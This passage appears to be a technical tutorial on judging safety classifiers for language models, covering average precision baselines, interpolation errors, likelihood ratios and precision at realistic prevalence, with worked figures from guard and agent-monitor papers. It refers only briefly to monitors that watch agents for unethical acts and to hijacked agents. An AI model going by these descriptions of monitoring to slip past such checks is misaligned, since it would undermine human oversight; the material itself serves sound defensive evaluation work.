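The detector is the same in every row, yet its rescaled AP falls from 0.58 to 0.14. So a rescaled AP of 0.5 on one dataset and 0.3 on another does not show that the detector worked better on the first. Abbasi and colleagues deal with this by recomputing AP at fixed prevalences between 1% and 10%. Rescaling also doesn't correct for a badly built test set. If all the harmful prompts are long and all the harmless ones are short, a detector that measures only length gets a rescaled AP of 1.

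### Precision-recall-gain curves and the lowest possible AP

Flach and Kull (2015) rescale both axes before drawing the curve, instead of rescaling the area afterwards. Williams gives their formulas:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) · precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) · recall)

The classifier from the earlier sections, with a recall of 0.80, an FPR of 0.10 and a prevalence of 0.30, has a precision gain of 0.875 and a recall gain of 0.89. A random scorer has a precision gain of 0 at every recall, so its curve runs along the bottom of the plot and the area under it is 0.

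The plot also shows the F1 floor, which is the F1 of the "always unsafe" classifier. Applying the gain formula to F1 gives the average of the precision gain and the recall gain. "Always unsafe" has a recall gain of 1 and a precision gain of 0, which average 0.5. Every point on the line from the top left corner to the bottom right has the same average, and therefore the same F1, 2π/(1+π). A detector beats the floor only at thresholds where its curve is above this line.

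Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, which does not depend on prevalence. Recall gain does depend on prevalence, and when prevalence is low, it stretches the left of the plot. With 1% of texts harmful, recalls from 1% to 2% take up as much of the horizontal axis as recalls from 2% to 100%. The area under the curve then mostly describes the few texts with the highest scores.

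The worst possible AP is not zero. A detector that scores every harmless text above every harmful one has an FPR of 1 before it catches anything, but its precision still rises as it starts to flag the harmful texts. Boyd and colleagues (2012) called the part of the plot below this worst curve the unachievable region. Putting FPR = 1 into the precision formula and taking the area gives

lowest AP = 1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π

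The lowest possible average precision (AP) is 0.35 at 55% prevalence and 0.036 at 7%. At low prevalence, it is roughly half the prevalence. A detector that ranks texts backwards is therefore hard to spot from its AP when harmful texts are rare. At 7% prevalence, its AP, rescaled so that chance is 0, cannot fall below −0.04, which looks like chance, while its AUROC would be 0.

### The missing baselines of an early guard paper

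*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's first guard and compared it with two moderation services by AUPRC. It followed *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which described OpenAI's moderation system. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so on a plain random sample of that traffic, an AUPRC of 0.05 would be over a hundred times the baseline.

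The main results table in *Llama Guard* has no baselines, but readers can calculate them from class counts. Inan and colleagues list 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses, each out of 13,997, and they tested on a random quarter of the data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts 522 unsafe examples among the 1,680 in OpenAI's moderation dataset. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a toxicity rate of 7.10%. The table below puts the rescaled value in brackets after each 2023 score.

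| Test set | Baseline | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts | 0.48 | 0.945 (0.89) | 0.764 (0.54) | 0.728 (0.47) |
| Own responses | 0.53 | 0.953 (0.90) | 0.769 (0.51) | 0.699 (0.36) |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.31 | 0.847 (0.78) | 0.856 (0.79) | 0.787 (0.69) |
| ToxicChat | 0.07 | 0.626 (0.60) | 0.588 (0.56) | 0.532 (0.50) |

Relative to the baselines, Perspective API, a Google service for spotting toxic comments, does about equally well on ToxicChat and on Llama Guard's own prompts, although its score is much lower on ToxicChat (0.532 versus 0.728).

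The ToxicChat baseline depends on which examples the evaluator uses. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses only the test examples that people labelled, 362 harmful and 2,491 safe, which raises the baseline to 0.127. The choice also affects Perspective API's results because Lin and colleagues, to save work, labelled texts non-toxic without reading them if Perspective API gave them a very low score. On the full dataset, Perspective API ranks those texts correctly because its own scores determined their labels.

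Baselines matter even more in the results for each harm category. To score the two services on a category, Inan and colleagues dropped texts from the other harm categories and kept the safe ones. Perspective API got 0.110 on prompts about drugs and other controlled substances, and 0.107 on prompts about self-harm. The baselines, calculated from the class counts, are 0.073 and 0.012, so the first score is 1.5 times chance and the second almost nine times. On responses about controlled substances, OpenAI's service got 0.067, slightly below the baseline of 0.081, which is unsurprising because it has no drugs category. The samples are small, with only about 22 self-harm prompts in the test quarter.

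Before fine-tuning, the underlying Llama 2 model produced only malformed outputs on ToxicChat, and Inan and colleagues set its AUPRC to zero, which is an impossible value. A model that gives no usable output gives every text the same score, so its AP equals π, about 0.07.

### Baselines in guard papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent guard papers don't usually print the baseline. The results table in *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.654 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.970 for a version fine-tuned on Taiwanese prompts, but no baseline. The paper does state that 20% of its 665 test prompts are harmful, so readers can calculate the rescaled values, which are 0.57 and 0.96.

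*SafeVision* (2025), which presents a guard for images, compares five models by AUPRC in each harm category but includes no random scorer. Llama Guard 3 gets 0.0057 in one category, which could be chance performance even though it looks like complete failure. The lowest possible AP is about half the category's share of the test images, so if 0.0057 was computed correctly, the category makes up at most about 1.1% of them.

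*GuardNet* (2025), a jailbreak filter, reports an AP of 100% on two sets of prompts and 99.7% on a third. The baseline hardly matters at values this high unless nearly every prompt in the set is an attack. Many other guard papers do not use AP. The main benchmark tables in *HaloGuard 1.0* and *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, report F1, so readers need the F1 floor instead.

### Guards that return only a label

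A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no adjustable threshold, so each of its curves has only one measured point. On the ROC plot, straight lines join that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under them equals the balanced accuracy, which is 0.85 for the running example. This area is calculated from the two error rates, so reporting it as an AUROC adds no information, and it is not comparable with the AUROC of a detector that outputs graded scores.

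Some evaluators leave guards that don't output a probability out of AP comparisons. *RigorLLM* (2024) gives only an F1 for NeMo Guardrails, which returned yes or no. Inan and colleagues did the same for GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure service, because neither gave a probability. However, Azure returned a severity from 0 to 6, which would have allowed a coarse curve with up to six real points.

Others compute a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its first output token. *ShieldGemma* (2024) does this for GPT-4, which Inan and colleagues had left out a year earlier. There are at least two methods. Chu and colleagues use the probability of the first token if it is "unsafe", and one minus that probability if it is "safe". *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) takes only the probabilities of the two label tokens and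 rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives "safe" 0.6, "unsafe" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.3, the first method yields a score of 0.40 and the second 0.14. The two methods can therefore rank the same texts differently.

Rebuilt scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%. Scores can be more extreme when a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave its label without reasoning had much smoother scores.

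Scores that are bunched close together do not affect AUROC or AP as long as they stay distinct, because both metrics depend only on the order of the texts. A score of 0.99999 still ranks above 0.9999, but rounding to a few decimals can make them equal, so it is safer to save log-probabilities than rounded probabilities. Some methods create ties by design. For example, *MoVa* gives the chosen label a probability of exactly 1 if the opposite label is not among the model's 20 most likely tokens.

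### Ties and interpolation

Texts with tied scores should enter the curve as one step. If software instead ranks them in file order, and the file lists the harmful texts first, a detector that gives every text the same score gets a perfect average precision (AP).

Even when software handles ties correctly, it has to join the measured points on each curve. A straight line is correct on the ROC plot, because TPR and FPR would rise in proportion if the detector took tied texts in random order. Precision does not change linearly with recall, so joining points on the precision-recall plot with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule) gives the wrong area. Software also commonly starts the precision-recall curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, a point that the detector may never reach.

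The running example's label-only guard has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.77, and its AP is 0.68 with the usual step-by-step calculation. Taking the tied prompts in random order would give 0.71 on average, and the trapezoidal rule gives 0.82. The trapezoidal rule can also underestimate AP. For the ten prompts at the start of this section, it gives 0.68, while AP is 0.72.

Trivial classifiers gain the most from the trapezoidal rule. For "always unsafe", the rule draws a line from (0, 1) to (1, π), with area (1+π)/2. This is 0.54 at 7% prevalence and 0.78 at 55%, which would easily beat the detector with an AP of 0.60 in the first example. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (Miao and Zhu, 2020) correctly gives π as the baseline for random guessing, but its algorithm uses trapezoids and starts from a precision of 1, so a feature with the same value for every example would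 get an area of (1+π)/2.

Chu and colleagues also use the trapezoidal rule to compute AUPRC. On their test set, where 20% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that gives every prompt the same score would get 0.60 if the curve starts at a precision of 1. They interpret the rise in AUPRC to 0.970 as confirming that fine-tuning made the guard better at separating the classes, regardless of threshold. The guard clearly improved, since its recall rose from 0.564 to 0.940 and its FPR fell from 0.026 to 0.002. But the trapezoidal rule gives 0.97 from the new guard's labels alone, so the AUPRC adds little evidence beyond the recall and FPR.

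### Which curve to prefer when harmful texts are rare

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that the precision-recall plot is more informative than the ROC plot when one class is much rarer than the other. A detector with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 is close to the top left corner of an ROC plot and looks good. If 1% of texts are harmful, its precision is 0.07, so 93% of its flags are false alarms. The precision-recall plot shows this precision directly, but a reader of the ROC plot has to calculate it. Miao and Zhu make the same argument and add that in fraud detection or medical diagnosis people care mostly about the rare class.

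A classifier can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a usable threshold. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, a jailbreak detector had an average AUROC of 0.935 but caught only 12.5% of attacks when its threshold was set for a 1% FPR.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the broader claim that imbalance makes AUPRC the better metric for comparing models. They express both areas using the FPRs measured when the threshold is set at each harmful text's score in turn. AUROC is one minus the average of these FPRs. AUPRC is one minus a weighted average, in which each FPR is multiplied by (1−π) and divided by the share of all texts that the detector flags at that threshold. The detector flags few texts at high thresholds, so AUPRC gives much more weight to false positives with very high scores.

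Among the ten prompts, a harmless one ranks directly above a harmful one in two places, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 1/21, or 0.05, but swapping the upper pair raises AP by 0.11 and swapping the lower pair by only 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. They therefore argue that the choice between the metrics should depend on which mistakes are serious, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, or when missing a positive is especially serious. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups is not a concern.

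Their fairness objection is that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, they repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept whichever version scored best. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, but selecting by AUPRC made it worse within the group with fewer positives. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the bias grew as the difference in rates increased. The proof behind this objection assumes that scores are perfectly calibrated in the low-rate group, which is rarely true of guards. Still, a developer who chooses between versions of a guard by AP could neglect a language in which harmful prompts are rare.

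The team also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The source they cited most often argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, but does not recommend the *area* under it. Miao and Zhu likewise cite the argument about the curve, which does not support their conclusion that their algorithm should maximise the area.

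The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss what a person can see on a plot, while McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with choosing between models by a single number. They answer the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high by saying that its height doesn't matter in a comparison, as long as the better model scores higher. That answer works for someone choosing between two models but is less useful to a reader who has one score and wants to know whether the detector is any good. AUROC is more convenient than AP for recognising a random scorer, because its baseline is 0.5 on every test set with both classes, whereas AP has to be reported with π.

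For guards that block users, false alarms are a serious problem, which favours AP on McDermott and colleagues' own criteria. But the weight AP gives to the top of the ranking depends on the prevalence in the test set. For example, a strict threshold might have a recall of 0.2 and an FPR of 1%, and a loose one a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 30%. AP then gives the FPR at the strict threshold about six times as much weight as the FPR at the loose one on a balanced test set, and about 26 times as much at 1% prevalence. An AP from a test set that is half harmful therefore understates how much the highest-scoring harmless texts will matter in real use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports the areas under both curves, as well as the recall at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, which does not depend on the test set's prevalence.

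## Using likelihood ratios to tell a weak detector from a useless one

An ROC curve covers every threshold, but a guard in a product runs at one. At that threshold the classifier has one TPR and one FPR, and dividing the first by the second gives the positive likelihood ratio:

LR+ = TPR / FPR

This is how many times more often the classifier flags a harmful text than a harmless one. The negative likelihood ratio makes the same comparison for texts that the classifier lets through:

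LR− = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

The running example, with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, has an LR+ of 8 and an LR− of 0.22.

Both ratios come from medical testing. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) explains them using smoking history as a test for obstructive airway disease. Of 148 patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 40 years or more, compared with 1.4% of 144 patients without it, so the likelihood ratio for that history is about 20. According to the paper, a ratio above 10 is usually considered strong evidence for ruling a disease in, and a ratio below 0.1 strong evidence for ruling it out. Those thresholds suit a clinic where perhaps one patient in ten has the disease, but they are too lenient for a safety classifier that screens traffic in which harmful prompts are far rarer.

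### Prior odds and posterior odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 30% of prompts are harmful, the odds that a random prompt is harmful are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone has run the classifier.

The derivation of the precision formula gave πN·TPR correct flags and (1−π)N·FPR false alarms. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives the odds that a flagged text is harmful:

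posterior odds = [π / (1−π)] × (TPR / FPR) = prior odds × LR+

In the running example, the odds that a flagged prompt is harmful are 0.43 × 8 ≈ 3.43, which matches the 240 correct flags and 70 false alarms in the confusion matrix. These odds correspond to a probability of 3.43/4.43, or 0.77, which is the precision. For an unflagged prompt, we use LR− instead, and the odds that it is harmful are 0.43 × 0.22 ≈ 0.095, or 60 to 630.

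A classifier that ignores its input has equal TPR and FPR. If it flags anything, its LR+ is 1, so a flag doesn't change the odds that an input is unsafe. "Always unsafe" has an LR+ of 1 and an undefined LR−, because it lets nothing through. "Always safe" has an LR− of 1 and an undefined LR+, because it flags nothing. On a finite test set, the LR+ of a coin flip will be close to 1 but seldom exactly 1.

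LR+ can also change greatly when balanced accuracy hardly does. With recall at 0.80, cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% raises LR+ from 80 to 800 but raises balanced accuracy only from 0.895 to about 0.900.

### Two models with the same F1

In the R-Judge audit by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini both had an F1 of about 0.70, but their LR+ values are very different. Readers can calculate these values from the specificity and balanced accuracy reported in the audit.

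Recall is twice the balanced accuracy minus the specificity, and the FPR is one minus the specificity.

- Llama-3.1-8B has a specificity of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Its recall is 1.04 − 0.04 = 1.00, its FPR is 0.96, and its LR+ is 1.00/0.96 = 1.04.
- o3-mini has a specificity of 0.97 and a balanced accuracy of 0.76. Its recall is 1.52 − 0.97 = 0.55, its FPR is 0.03, and its LR+ is 0.55/0.03 = 18.

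The odds that a record is unsafe are 301 to 270, or 1.11, before any verdict. An "unsafe" verdict from Llama-3.1-8B raises them to 1.16, while the same verdict from o3-mini raises them to about 20.

Rounding matters much more for o3-mini than for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's two-decimal figures allow an LR+ from 1.03 to 1.05, which doesn't change the conclusion. But o3-mini's FPR of 0.03 could be between 0.025 and 0.035, and that alone means its LR+ could be from about 16 to 22. With 270 benign records, a specificity that rounds to 0.97 can only mean seven, eight or nine false alarms. The audit also reports o3-mini's F1 to three decimals, as 0.702. If the model gave a usable verdict on all 571 records, the only counts that match these figures are eight false alarms and 167 correct flags, which give an LR+ of 18.7.

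The table adds three more models from the audit.

| Model | F1 | Recall | FPR | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0 to 0.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 18 | 0.46 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 6.0 | 0.19 |

Mistral-Nemo and Claude-3-Haiku have nearly the same F1, but Mistral-Nemo is a weak detector and Claude-3-Haiku, on these records, is a useless one. Sampling error doesn't blur the difference. Deeks and Altman note that a likelihood ratio is a ratio of two proportions, so the usual confidence interval for such ratios applies. With P harmful and N harmless examples, the 95% interval for the natural logarithm of LR+ is

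ln(LR+) ± 1.96 · √(1/TP − 1/P + 1/FP − 1/N)

The interval for the likelihood ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.0 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.9 to 1.2 for Claude-3-Haiku, which includes 1. For Llama-3.1-8B it is about 1.01 to 1.07, so that model's flags probably do depend on the records, but too weakly to be of much use.

### Combining the two ratios

o3-mini has the better LR+ and DeepSeek-V3 the better LR−, so neither ratio alone settles which is the better detector. The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) merges them:

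DOR = LR+ / LR− = (TP · TN) / (FP · FN)

The DOR for the running example is 8/0.22, or 36. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues, 2026), which applies this measure from medical testing to significance tests, points out that the DOR is the ratio of the posterior odds after a positive result to the posterior odds after a negative one. The prior odds cancel, so the odds of harm in the running example are 36 times as high for a flagged prompt as for an unflagged one, at any prevalence.

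*The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) recommends the DOR for comparing tests when the balance between false alarms and misses is not an immediate concern. A DOR of 1 means no discrimination. The paper's example compares three kinds of scan for ovarian cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Ultrasound has an LR+ of 10, an LR− of 0.33 and a DOR of 31, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has an LR+ of 4.8, an LR− of 0.06 and a DOR of 77. MRI therefore ranks higher on the DOR, even though a positive ultrasound is stronger evidence of cancer than a positive MRI.

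That is a good reason not to rank guards by the DOR. o3-mini's is about 41 and DeepSeek-V3's about 32, which makes them look similar, although one misses 45% of unsafe records and the other 16%. The problem is worse for near-constant classifiers, because the DOR rises steeply as recall or specificity approaches 1. Llama-3.1-8B's recall is between 0.985 and 1. If it missed four unsafe records, its DOR would be about 3.5. If it missed none, the formula would divide by zero, and the usual fix of adding 0.5 to every cell would give a DOR of nearly 30, close to DeepSeek-V3's, even though Llama-3.1-8B calls almost everything unsafe.

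A poor detector can also have a DOR that seems high. *Limitations of the odds ratio in gauging the performance* (2004) gives the example of a medical marker with an odds ratio of 3, which many epidemiologists would call a strong association. At an FPR of 10%, the marker detects only 25% of cases, so its LR+ is 2.5 and it is about as good a classifier as Mistral-Nemo.

### Recovering a missing false-positive rate

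Many guard papers print precision and recall but not the FPR. The odds rule supplies it, because precision divided by one minus precision is the posterior odds. Setting that equal to prior odds times TPR/FPR and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [π / (1−π)] · TPR · (1 − precision) / precision

Here π is the prevalence in the test set. In the running example the precision is 0.774, so the FPR is 0.43 × 0.80 × 0.226/0.774, or 0.10, as it should be. If a paper gives F1 and recall only, the reader can get precision first:

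precision = F1 · TPR / (2·TPR − F1)

LR+ needs even less. It is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, so precision and prevalence are enough.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), on a guard against jailbreaks and prompt injections, compares two runs on 945 chatbot replies, 6.5% of them harmful. Precision was 0.689 in the first run and 0.568 in the second. The prior odds are 0.065/0.935, or 0.070, and the posterior odds are 2.22 and 1.31. Dividing posterior odds by prior odds gives an LR+ of about 32 for the first run and 19 for the second. Both are strong detectors, even though a precision of 0.568 may look weak.

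The paper attributes the drop to fifteen more false positives and one more missed harmful reply, which is enough to work out the whole confusion matrix. A share of 6.5% means 61 replies were harmful. The only whole numbers that fit both precisions are 51 true positives and 23 false positives in the first run, and 50 and 38 in the second. Recall in the first run was therefore 0.836, and the formula then gives an FPR of 0.026, or 23 of the 884 harmless replies. In the second run the FPR was 0.043.

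Readers cannot calculate FPR or LR+ from F1 and recall without the test set's prevalence, which can change both results greatly. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports an F1 of 97.85% and a recall of 96.70% for its guard on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, which implies a precision of 99.0%. If the test set were balanced, the guard would have an FPR of 0.9% and an LR+ of about 100. If it had nine attacks for each harmless prompt, the FPR would be 8.5% and the LR+ would be 11, and a classifier that always answers "unsafe" would score an F1 of 95%.

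When a paper reports all the rates, the same arithmetic can check whether they are consistent. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests models on a related task, finding invented references in bibliographies, where the positive class is a fabricated entry. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher F1 than Llama 4 Maverick (0.727 against 0.707) but is close to useless, with an FPR of 0.702 and an LR+ of 1.3. Llama 4 Maverick has an FPR of 0.146 and an LR+ of 4.2. Solving the odds rule for π instead of the FPR gives about 0.54 for both models, which agrees with the 54.2% of fabricated entries in one of the benchmark's splits. For a checker that gave a verdict on only 93% of entries, the result is 0.53. The scoring leaves out entries on which a language model abstains, which seems to have changed the class proportions slightly.

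### When the published figures are averages

All these formulas assume that the numbers come from one confusion matrix. Papers often average each metric over several datasets or training runs, and values recovered from those averages can be badly wrong.

Suppose a guard is tested on two datasets, each with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. On the first, it flags all the harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.67. On the second, it flags 20 harmful prompts and nothing else, for a precision of 1. The average recall is 0.60 and the average precision is 0.83. With π at 0.5, the formula gives an FPR of 0.12 from these averages. The true average FPR is 0.25, so the formula understates it by about half and raises the apparent LR+ from 2.4 to 5.

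F1 can reveal that precision and recall were averaged across datasets. The guard's F1 is 0.80 on the first dataset and 0.33 on the second, with a mean of 0.57, but the harmonic mean of the averaged precision and recall is 0.70. In any single confusion matrix F1 lies between precision and recall, and 0.57 is below both. Averaging can only lower F1 relative to that harmonic mean, so if a printed F1 is too high for its precision and recall, the cause is more likely to be a typing error, a different positive class or a different threshold. A recovered FPR above 1 is another sign that the inputs are inconsistent with each other.

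Some papers mix conventions in one comparison. *SALLIE* (2026), on detecting jailbreaks and injections from a model's internal states, pools the counts from all test datasets for methods that ran once. For a method trained with three random seeds, it computes F1 and the error rates for each seed and averages them. Averaging over seeds distorts the results less than averaging over datasets, because every seed is tested on the same examples. The mean recall and mean FPR therefore equal the rates in the pooled counts, and their ratio is a sensible LR+. Only the mean precision and mean F1 are unsafe to use for working back to the underlying rates. *SALLIE* also prints the full counts in an appendix, so readers don't have to reconstruct them.

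### Slopes on the ROC plot

On the ROC plot, LR+ is the slope of the line from the origin to the guard's operating point. In the running example, that point is (0.10, 0.80), so LR+ is 8. LR− is the slope of the line from the operating point to the upper-right corner, which here is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. A random scorer's operating points lie on the diagonal, where both slopes are 1.

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, warn against a long-standing confusion between LR+ and the slope of the ROC curve. The curve's slope at a point is the likelihood ratio of one exact score, meaning how many times as common that score is among positives as among negatives. In their example, a blood sugar of 98 mg/dL or more as a test for diabetes has a recall of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05, so LR+ is 12. A reading of exactly 98 has a likelihood ratio of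 only 2.68. LR+ is higher because it also counts patients with readings well above 98, who are much more likely to have diabetes.

The difference matters when considering a lower threshold. Suppose the guard in the running example moves from (0.10, 0.80) to a looser setting at (0.30, 0.90). LR+ at the new setting is 3, which still looks useful. But the newly flagged prompts include 10% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, so their own likelihood ratio is 0.5, and each is less likely to be harmful than a prompt drawn at random. The same calculation gives the likelihood ratio of a middle label such as "controversial", which is the slope between the strict and loose operating points.

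Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, writing about tools that predict violent re-arrest, proves that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves LR+ unchanged at the corresponding threshold. The transformation moves no case past another, so the same cases get flagged. A developer who recalibrates a guard may end up with more honest probabilities, but each flag is worth what it was worth before. (Pollanen puts the LR+ of current re-arrest tools at roughly 2 to 6, so weak detectors with serious consequences are not peculiar to language models.)

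### What a high LR+ can hide

LR+ is least stable for the guards that look best, because its denominator is the FPR. In Deeks and Altman's smoking example, the likelihood ratio of 20 has a 95% interval of 5 to 83 because only two patients without the disease had smoked that much. o3-mini had eight false alarms, which gives an interval of about 9 to 37. That whole interval is still far from Llama-3.1-8B's LR+, but it is too wide to justify ranking o3-mini above a model with an LR+ of 15.

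LR+ has no finite value when a classifier raises no false alarms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests small decision models as guards against prompt injection, and every model with at least four billion parameters flagged none of the 125 harmless prompts. The 95% interval for the FPR still reaches 2.9%, so if such a model caught 90% of attacks, a cautious reader could conclude only that its LR+ is probably above 31. A smaller model raised one false alarm, for an FPR of 0.8%. At the same recall, that one false alarm would change the LR+ from infinite to 112. With so few false alarms, it is better to divide recall by the upper end of the FPR's interval.

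LR+ also does not penalise missed harm. ShieldGemma-27B had 100% precision and 1.0% recall on R-Judge in the HazardAuditor evaluation, so its LR+ is infinite. But its LR− is 0.99, so a record it lets through is almost as likely to be unsafe as it was before classification. Papers that report LR+ should report LR− beside it.

Neither ratio contains π, so both are easier to apply across settings than precision, which is why Deeks and Altman recommend them to doctors. But they still depend on which harmful and harmless examples the test set contains. Glas and colleagues raise the same concern about the DOR, which varies with disease severity in the patients tested.

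*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports two detectors with similar recall but very different false positive rates on the same harmless texts. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to use in its answer.) A public classifier from ProtectAI caught 88.8% of the malicious records and flagged 7.0% of the harmless ones, an LR+ of 13. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% and flagged 69.0%, an LR+ of 1.3, so its flags were only slightly better evidence of an attack than a coin toss. The harmless records included documentation and how-to text, which contain many ordinary instructions, and the paper argues that a detector that never sees the user's question cannot tell these from injected ones. The 1.3 describes Prompt-Guard-86M on documents like these, and its LR+ could well be much higher on harmless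 text without instructions.

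## Working out precision at the prevalence of real use

A likelihood ratio measures how strong a flag is as evidence, but the people who answer the alerts also need to know the guard's precision in real use. Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful inputs than real traffic, so reported precision and F1 tend to be much higher than they would be in real use. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the TPR and FPR on the test set, then putting them into the precision formula with a realistic prevalence.

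### Why test sets contain so many attacks

Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations, found in searches up to September 2026, of detectors that read agent records. In the test sets that had both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

A test set needs many harmful prompts to measure recall accurately. Suppose an evaluator can afford to label 1,000 prompts. If 1% are harmful, a guard that catches eight of the ten has a 95% interval for recall of 44% to 97%. If half are harmful and the guard catches 400 of the 500, the interval narrows to 76% to 83%. The balanced set also leaves 500 harmless prompts for measuring the false positive rate, so it is an efficient way to measure both error rates.

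Other proportions follow from how the builders made the data and were not meant as estimates of real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's unethical act from the innocent-looking steps before it, and pairs each unethical record with an ethical one for the same task. AgentDojo combines each user task with several attacks, so 85% of the AgentDojo records that Abbasi and colleagues used were compromised.

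### How common harmful inputs are

Few estimates of prevalence have been published. *PreAct-Bench* puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of what users send to deployed chatbots, citing two chat datasets from 2023 and 2024. One of them, ToxicChat, has a toxicity rate of 7.1%. Its prompts came from a public demo of an early open chatbot, and people trying out a demo may well misbehave more than people using a product at work. The definition of harm matters even more. Markov and colleagues found a rate of 0.04% in 2022, about 200 times lower than the 8% figure, but that rate was for self-harm alone.

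*PreAct-Bench* also uses the 8%, which is a rate of malicious user queries, as the rate at which agents misbehave. It acknowledges that this is only the closest proxy available.

For prompt injections and hijacked agents, papers usually assume the prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues use attack rates of 1% to 10%, with the lower limit set by the number of records they had. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calls a ratio of 999 harmless inputs to one injection realistic but cites no measurement. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who chat directly with a model have little reason to plant instructions against themselves. A company that screens all the traffic to its model should therefore see a lower rate of injections than an application that reads strangers' emails.

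Prevalence also depends on the unit the detector scores. If 2% of an agent's sessions contain one planted instruction, and each session has ten tool outputs, the prevalence is 0.2% for a detector that scores each output separately.

Operators can't easily work out the prevalence from a guard's alert rate. The running example, with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, would flag 10.7% of inputs at 1% prevalence and 10.0% if there were no harmful inputs at all. A small error in the FPR would hide the difference. But an operator can check a random sample of alerts by hand, which measures precision without an estimate of prevalence.

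### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

At that rate, if a detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If its recall falls to 0.7, 58% are still correct. But if its FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do. Recall cannot exceed 1, so raising it cannot make up for such a small base rate, while almost every record could trigger a false alarm.

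The site and its base rate are hypothetical. Axelsson also had to guess what share of false alarms a security officer would tolerate, and chose about half, because there were no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false, so a precision of about 50% is a lenient target.

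### The running example in real use

Recall and FPR stay at 0.80 and 0.10 in every row below. Only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence π | Alerts per 1,000 inputs | False alerts per 1,000 | Precision | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (test set) | 310 | 70 | 0.77 | 0.3 |
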